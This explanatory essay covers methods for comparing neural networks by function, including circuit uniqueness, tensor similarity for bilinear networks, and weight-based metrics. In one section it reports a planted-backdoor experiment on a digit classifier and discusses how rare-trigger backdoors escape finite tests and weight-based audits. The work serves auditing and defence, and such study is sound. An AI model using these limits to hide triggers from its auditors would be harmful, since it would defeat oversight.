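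Some of this variety may be redundancy. If a network contains two working copies of a circuit, the two explanations are compatible, and listing both is more complete. Redundancy does not explain why two different algorithms pass the same intervention test on the same network. The networks are tiny, and the experiment cannot establish how many explanations would pass the same tests in a language model, where nobody can check them all.

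Méloux and colleagues also respond pragmatically to their own result, suggesting that an explanation may not have to be unique. If it predicts what the model will do, or lets someone reliably change the model's behaviour, it is useful even if another explanation does equally well. They add that people who want an explanation to provide understanding may need stricter criteria.

The pragmatic reply is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a single model, but it is less helpful for comparing two. A researcher who looks for the same algorithm in two networks may find it in both, even though a different algorithm would have fitted one of them just as well. Finding the same explanation twice is good evidence of a shared mechanism only if the researcher has also tried the main alternatives and they failed.

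### Checks that narrow the gap

The simplest additional test is to compare outputs on new inputs. In the toy example, the replacement's output differs from the original's on (1, 1, 0). *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow prompt format, which leaves open whether the model uses the same circuit when the format changes. A circuit that fails on new prompts may still describe how the model handles the old ones, since a model can switch mechanisms. Success on new prompts also can't distinguish between two algorithms that give correct outputs on every input.

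Interventions can separate some of those cases if they include both corrupting parts of a normal run and restoring parts of a corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two. Corrupting one of two redundant components has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both components, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring one alone does nothing. Using both tests makes it less likely that a circuit leaves out a backup component.

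Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit to be relatively unique if it is both faithful and complete (it leaves out no important component). Completeness is hard to test. One approach is to ablate further components at random and check that the circuit and the full model still behave alike, but this takes a lot of compute, and it is unclear which ablations to choose.

Requiring two mechanisms to match on intermediate values as well as outputs limits how far they can diverge. For example, two programs may both sort the list 4, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4 but have different lists after one pass. A program that repeatedly swaps neighbours that are out of order has 3, 2, 1, 4, while one that swaps the smallest number with the first has 1, 3, 2, 4. Transcoders face a similar constraint because they have to reproduce the output of every feedforward block they replace, not just the model's final answer.

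Models that meet this constraint can still differ within a block, which is where Olah's memorised feature appeared. Comparing how the blocks respond to small changes can reveal some of these differences. Intermediate values are easiest to compare when a circuit or replacement model keeps the original model's layers. For two separately trained models, the researcher also needs a map between layers, which carries the same risks as stitching.

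## Can similarity be read from the weights without test inputs?

Comparisons of outputs, hidden activity and stitched hybrids all depend on test inputs, so they miss any difference that appears only on other inputs. The weights determine what a network does on every input, so a comparison based on weights could in principle cover all of them.

For some networks, a finite set of test inputs is enough to determine whether two of them compute the same function. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Finite Probes Suffice* for networks with analytic nonlinear functions, which include tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU. If a family of such networks has q adjustable weights, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs will distinguish any two members that compute different functions. A network with a million weights would therefore need about two million inputs, and the outputs would have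 to match exactly, without rounding. If the researcher also records hidden activity and the nonlinear function is invertible, the number of inputs needed falls to one more than the width of the widest layer, except for rare weight settings. The researcher can then solve for each layer's weights from the activity entering and leaving it.

No finite set of test inputs is enough to show that two ReLU networks compute the same function. The function ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − c), with m halfway between a and c, needs only three hidden units and is zero everywhere except between a and c. If a and c both lie in a gap between test inputs, adding this function to a network changes what it computes without changing any test result. A backdoor with a very rare trigger can go undetected for the same reason.

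Deciding from the weights whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is also hard in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives an efficient exact test for networks with one hidden layer. The test subtracts one network from the other, checks that all the bends cancel, and evaluates the remaining linear function at a few points. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, and no known efficient method handles every case.

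Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found an efficient way to test from the weights whether two networks compute the same function. It works for a class of "bottleneck" networks with two hidden layers, provided the weights avoid certain coincidences. Even in this class, networks that compute the same function can differ by more than the order and scaling of their units. For example, ReLU(z) equals z + ReLU(−z), so a unit can become active on the opposite side of its boundary if other units supply the missing linear term.

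Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid these difficulties by using networks that multiply activations together instead of applying ReLU. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match.

### Why a plain comparison of weights fails

Suppose a network computes y = x1·x2 by multiplying the outputs of two linear maps, L and R. L has weights (1, 0) and returns x1, while R has weights (0, 1) and returns x2. A second network swaps the maps, so L is (0, 1) and R is (1, 0). Both networks give the same output on every input, but the cosine between their weights, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), is 0, as it would be for two unrelated networks.

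Reordering and rescaling units cause the same problem in ordinary networks. Any useful comparison of weights has to remove such differences first.

### How tensor similarity works

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed tensor similarity in May 2026. It applies to networks made of bilinear layers, which compute

output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input x includes a constant 1, so the layer can also produce linear and constant terms.

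The three matrices combine into one weight tensor:

A_kij = Σ_h D_kh·L_hi·R_hj.

Each entry of the tensor is the coefficient of xᵢ·xⱼ in output k. For a single output, the tensor is a square table. In the example above, the first network's table has a 1 in row 1, column 2, and the second network's table has the 1 in row 2, column 1.

Since x1·x2 equals x2·x1, only the sum of their two entries affects the output. Symmetrisation averages every entry with its mirror image, which gives each network a table with ½ in both positions. Each quadratic polynomial has exactly one symmetric table, so the symmetrised table depends only on the function. The same holds for polynomials of higher degree.

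Symmetrisation also removes false similarity. Suppose one network's table has rows (1, 10) and (−10, 0), and another's has rows (0, 10) and (−10, 1). The 10 and −10 cancel in each network's output, so the first network computes x1² and the second computes x2². The cosine between the raw tables is 200/201, or about 0.995, while the cosine between the symmetrised tables is 0.

Tensor similarity is the cosine between two symmetrised tensors:

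similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖).

It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. It therefore treats a classifier as identical to a copy with all its raw scores doubled, even though the copy is more confident.

The version that the team recommends weights the coefficients so that ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, meaning independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For a layer with one output and no constant terms, the formula is

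average of f(x)·g(x) = 2·Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (Σ Aᵢᵢ)·(Σ Bᵢᵢ).

For x1² and x2² this gives 0 + 1 = 1. Each function paired with itself gives 2 + 1 = 3, so their similarity is 1/3. It is above zero because neither output is ever negative. The formula gives the exact average without sampling.

When the three toy networks are written as polynomials, tensor similarity is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C. The idle unit does not affect these scores because it adds nothing to the tensor.

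Stacking layers makes the tensor enormous, because each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. With 20 inputs and three layers, the tensor for one output has 21⁸ entries, or about 38 billion. The team avoids building it by working through the layers in order. At each layer they update a small matrix G, which compares every unit of network A with every unit of network B:

G_new = D_A·[(L_A·G·L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A·G·R_Bᵀ) + (L_A·G·R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A·G·L_Bᵀ)]·D_Bᵀ.

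G starts as the identity matrix. The sum of the diagonal of the final G replaces ⟨A, B⟩ in the cosine. For the two multiplying networks, the first term in the square brackets is 0 and the second is 1. Comparing either network with itself also gives a total of 1, so the similarity between the two is 1.

For deep networks this calculation is approximate, because it symmetrises each layer separately. One network might compute x1·x2·x3·x4 as (x1·x2)·(x3·x4) and another as (x1·x3)·(x2·x4). The function is the same, but no first-layer unit in one network overlaps with any in the other, so G and the score are both zero. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the calculation "a very tight approximation", and trained networks may rarely differ in this way. Still, a low score between deep networks does not prove that their functions differ, although a score of 1 does prove that they are the same up to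 scale.

### The hidden trigger

The team tested the metric on the house-number classifier with the planted backdoor, a network with a single bilinear layer of 256 units. After the extra training, the black diamond made the network output "9" 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test photographs stayed at 81%. The team compared checkpoints saved before and after the backdoor was added, and measured separation as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups.

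| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean photographs | 0.09 |
| Outputs on photographs with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" alone | 0.43 |

Outputs on triggered photographs separate the groups best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. The last row uses only the slice of the tensor that produces the score for "9". An auditor who did not know the target class could check all ten slices. But the backdoor also affected the slice for "4", perhaps because 4 and 9 look alike.

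The gain over weight cosine is modest here. All the checkpoints come from one training run, in which units mostly keep their positions, so this is close to the best case for comparing weights directly. The test also requires an earlier version of the model, and a drop in similarity shows that the function changed but not why.

The result may not carry over to deep networks. Two quadratic polynomials that agree throughout even a small region agree everywhere, so a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear network cannot affect only a few unusual inputs and must also change the outputs on Gaussian inputs. Deeper networks compute polynomials of much higher degree and can come closer to confining a change to inputs near the trigger. Such a change would contribute little to an average over Gaussian inputs.

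### Forgetting, modular addition and language

In another experiment, a classifier of the same design learned the digits 0 to 4 and then one more digit at a time. Next, it trained further on all ten digits as a control, then without the 9s, and finally with the 9s again. After the stage without 9s, the slice for "9" resembled its state before the network learned the digit and had almost no similarity to its state while the network could recognize it. The control stage caused no such change. Weight cosine and CKA on the outputs both showed much weaker patterns.

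The team also trained a second network from a different seed, took its tensors from before and after it learned "9", and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. They then compared the first network with this difference. Similarity fell when 9s disappeared from the first network's training data and recovered when they returned. This is a harder test than comparing checkpoints from one run, because there is no reason to expect the two networks' units to line up.

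A third network learned to add two whole numbers modulo 113. It fitted its training examples almost at once but took much longer to reach perfect accuracy on new ones, a delay known as grokking. The network does the addition using waves of particular frequencies, and these were still changing after accuracy had peaked. Tensor similarity tracked this change. The loss was also still falling, so an output measure more sensitive than accuracy would have shown that learning had not finished.

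The largest test used a two-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights, trained on about 4 billion tokens of text. Its attention layers were polynomial, and it had no feedforward blocks. Tensor similarity divided the model's 101 checkpoints into distinct periods, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

One of those other measures was the similarity of the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs, which is puzzling because tensor similarity is supposed to equal that quantity. The gap may come from the layer-by-layer approximation or from the model's final normalisation step, which is not a polynomial. The team did not investigate what had changed between the periods, so the experiment shows that the method can run on a small transformer, but not that the changes it found are important.

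### Gaussian inputs and real data

Tensor similarity covers all inputs, including many that will never occur. For example, x1·x2 and x1² have a tensor similarity of 0, but they always agree if x1 equals x2 in the real data. Tensor similarity can also be high for functions that differ on real data. It is about 0.995 for x1 and x1 + 0.1·x2, but if x2 is typically a hundred times larger than x1 in the data, the second function depends mostly on x2.

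Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small task, finding the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained one-layer networks on nine kinds of input and compared tensor similarity with output similarity on each kind. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight kinds and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. Networks trained on those inputs learn never to choose the last position. As a result, many of their weights hardly affect the answers but still affect the tensor.

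The eight high correlations are less reassuring than they look because most of the evidence comes from networks that had not learned the task well. The networks had no constant terms, so they gave the same output for x and −x, and their accuracy was about 50% or less on six of the nine kinds of input.

A commenter on Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' post objected that in language models, differences on random strings would make up a disproportionate share of the dissimilarity. One of the team replied that showing such differences was an advantage, and suggested weighting by a data set of interest instead of a Gaussian. An auditor looking for backdoors may well want the Gaussian version. Someone deciding whether a compressed model can replace the original would probably prefer the data-based version, but the result would then depend on the choice of data again.

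The metric's largest practical limit is that it works only on polynomial networks, so it cannot compare the ReLU networks and standard transformers that people already use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that polynomial networks perform comparably to standard ones.

### Same function, different steps

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also write that the metric verifies whether two sub-networks execute "identical internal logic". Their mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the sub-networks compute the same function. One network could compute (x1 + x2)² with a single unit that squares a sum, while another uses three units to compute x1², 2·x1·x2 and x2² and adds the results. The two networks have identical tensors, so their similarity is 1.

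Some researchers would call those two versions of one algorithm. Sorting a list and counting its duplicates are harder to treat as one algorithm, but if one single-layer polynomial network sorted, another counted, and both gave the same outputs on every input, the score would still be 1. The metric depends only on a network's function, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function. For deep networks, the layer-by-layer calculation does retain some information about the intermediate steps, as with the two ways of computing x1·x2·x3·x4, but it was not designed to measure them.

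Comparing smaller parts of the models would provide more evidence about mechanism, and the paper suggests doing this by applying the metric to separate paths through a model. If the two models were trained separately, a researcher would first have to match the hidden units where each path begins and ends, because those units have no shared order or scale.

### Options for ordinary networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) provides the closest counterpart to the Gaussian formula for ReLU networks. Its method estimates a network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the known input distribution, then uses the weights at each layer to estimate the means, covariances and sometimes higher-order statistics of the units' activity.

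For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method was roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. It was especially good at rare events. It estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small random network to copy another. To do this, they estimated from the weights how far apart the two networks' outputs were, which compares the networks without test inputs. But the guarantees apply only to wide networks with random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method does not account for, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

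Other methods already work on trained networks, but they do not fully measure functional similarity. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) compares two weight matrices directly. It treats each matrix as a set of vectors, often one per neuron. For every vector in one matrix, it finds the largest absolute cosine with any vector in the other, then does the same in reverse. It fits a Gumbel distribution, which models maximum values, to each set of best matches and averages the two location parameters. Reordering the vectors or changing their lengths does not affect the score.

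In Llama 3.1 8B, DOCS shows that neighbouring layers tend to have similar weights, with a cluster at layers 7 to 12. CKA gives a less clear pattern on the same matrices. Min and Wang link this to the fact that CKA gives any two orthogonal matrices the same score, however different they are.

DOCS suits this use because the layers of one transformer read from the same residual stream. In separately trained networks, the entries within each vector may also be in a different order, and DOCS does not correct for that. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a ReLU unit counts as a perfect match for one with opposite weights, although the two respond to opposite inputs. High similarity between weights is therefore weak evidence that two layers compute the same thing.

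Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, matches ReLU neurons by their activation regions, the sets of inputs on which they are active. Rescaling a neuron does not change its region. The distance between two neurons is the share of inputs that activate only one of them, among those that activate at least one. An algorithm then pairs the neurons of two layers to minimize the average distance.

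In practice, the method estimates each region from a sample of inputs, so it needs test inputs, although these can be random points instead of real data. Kutomanov trained two networks with 32 hidden neurons to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse, and both were about 99% accurate. On 16,000 points, the average distance between paired neurons was 0.156, or 0.170 with a faster approximation. Most pairs were close, but two had distances above 0.8. It is hard to judge whether 0.156 is low without knowing the average for two untrained networks. The average also weights every neuron equally, so a neuron that doesn't affect the output counts as much as one that determines it.

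Lin and colleagues train a network to predict CKA and other scores from the weights of two models. They represent each layer as a graph of all the computations leading up to it, so reordering hidden units only relabels the graph. For attention, they multiply pairs of matrices because the separate values of each matrix are partly arbitrary. Their method does not guarantee the same prediction after units are rescaled, although the prediction changed little in their ResNet tests.

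The method was tested on image networks that were not used to train it. For each network in a set, it chose five of 20 possible stitching connections to other networks, and these lost less accuracy than the connections chosen by the competing selection methods. Once the layers' graphs are encoded, comparing a pair is about 37 times faster than computing the scores from activity.

The method needs no test inputs at prediction time, but it was trained on CKA scores computed from activations on a fixed set of reference inputs. It therefore predicts CKA on inputs like those. A backdoor that none of the reference inputs triggers would not affect the scores the method was trained to predict.

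### The case against data-free metrics

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argued against judging networks from their weights alone. They criticised scores meant to measure how well a layer is trained, not how similar two networks are. The best known is alpha, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues of a weight matrix fall off. Its supporters hold that well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6.

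Several of these scores fail because they depend on the size of the weights, and rescaling the units of a ReLU network can make any such score arbitrarily large or small. Alpha avoids this problem because it depends on the ratios between eigenvalues.

Alpha is evidently a poor guide to whether a layer works. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested it by training 100 six-layer digit classifiers and resetting one layer at a time to its initial values. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but often moved alpha far outside the supposed good range. When they filled a layer with new random values instead, accuracy fell to about chance, yet some of those layers still had an alpha of around 5.

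The rescaling objection does not apply to tensor similarity, because rescaling or reordering a network's hidden units leaves the full tensor unchanged. The layer-by-layer calculation preserves this invariance. The exception is a deep network that computes the same polynomial through different intermediate products.

In the reset experiment, resetting a layer preserved the function only approximately. The altered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on about 96% to 97% of the test images, and they may differ much more on other inputs. If resetting a bilinear layer had the same effect, tensor similarity might drop sharply while test accuracy barely changed. That drop would be correct for a measure of similarity over all Gaussian inputs, though it would be a fault in a measure of performance on digits.

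Mason-Williams and colleagues say that any new data-free metric should at least distinguish resetting a layer from randomising it, and they recommend data-based measures until one does. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not run this test, but it would be easy to run on their bilinear classifiers by checking whether the original network is more similar to its reset versions than to its randomised ones.
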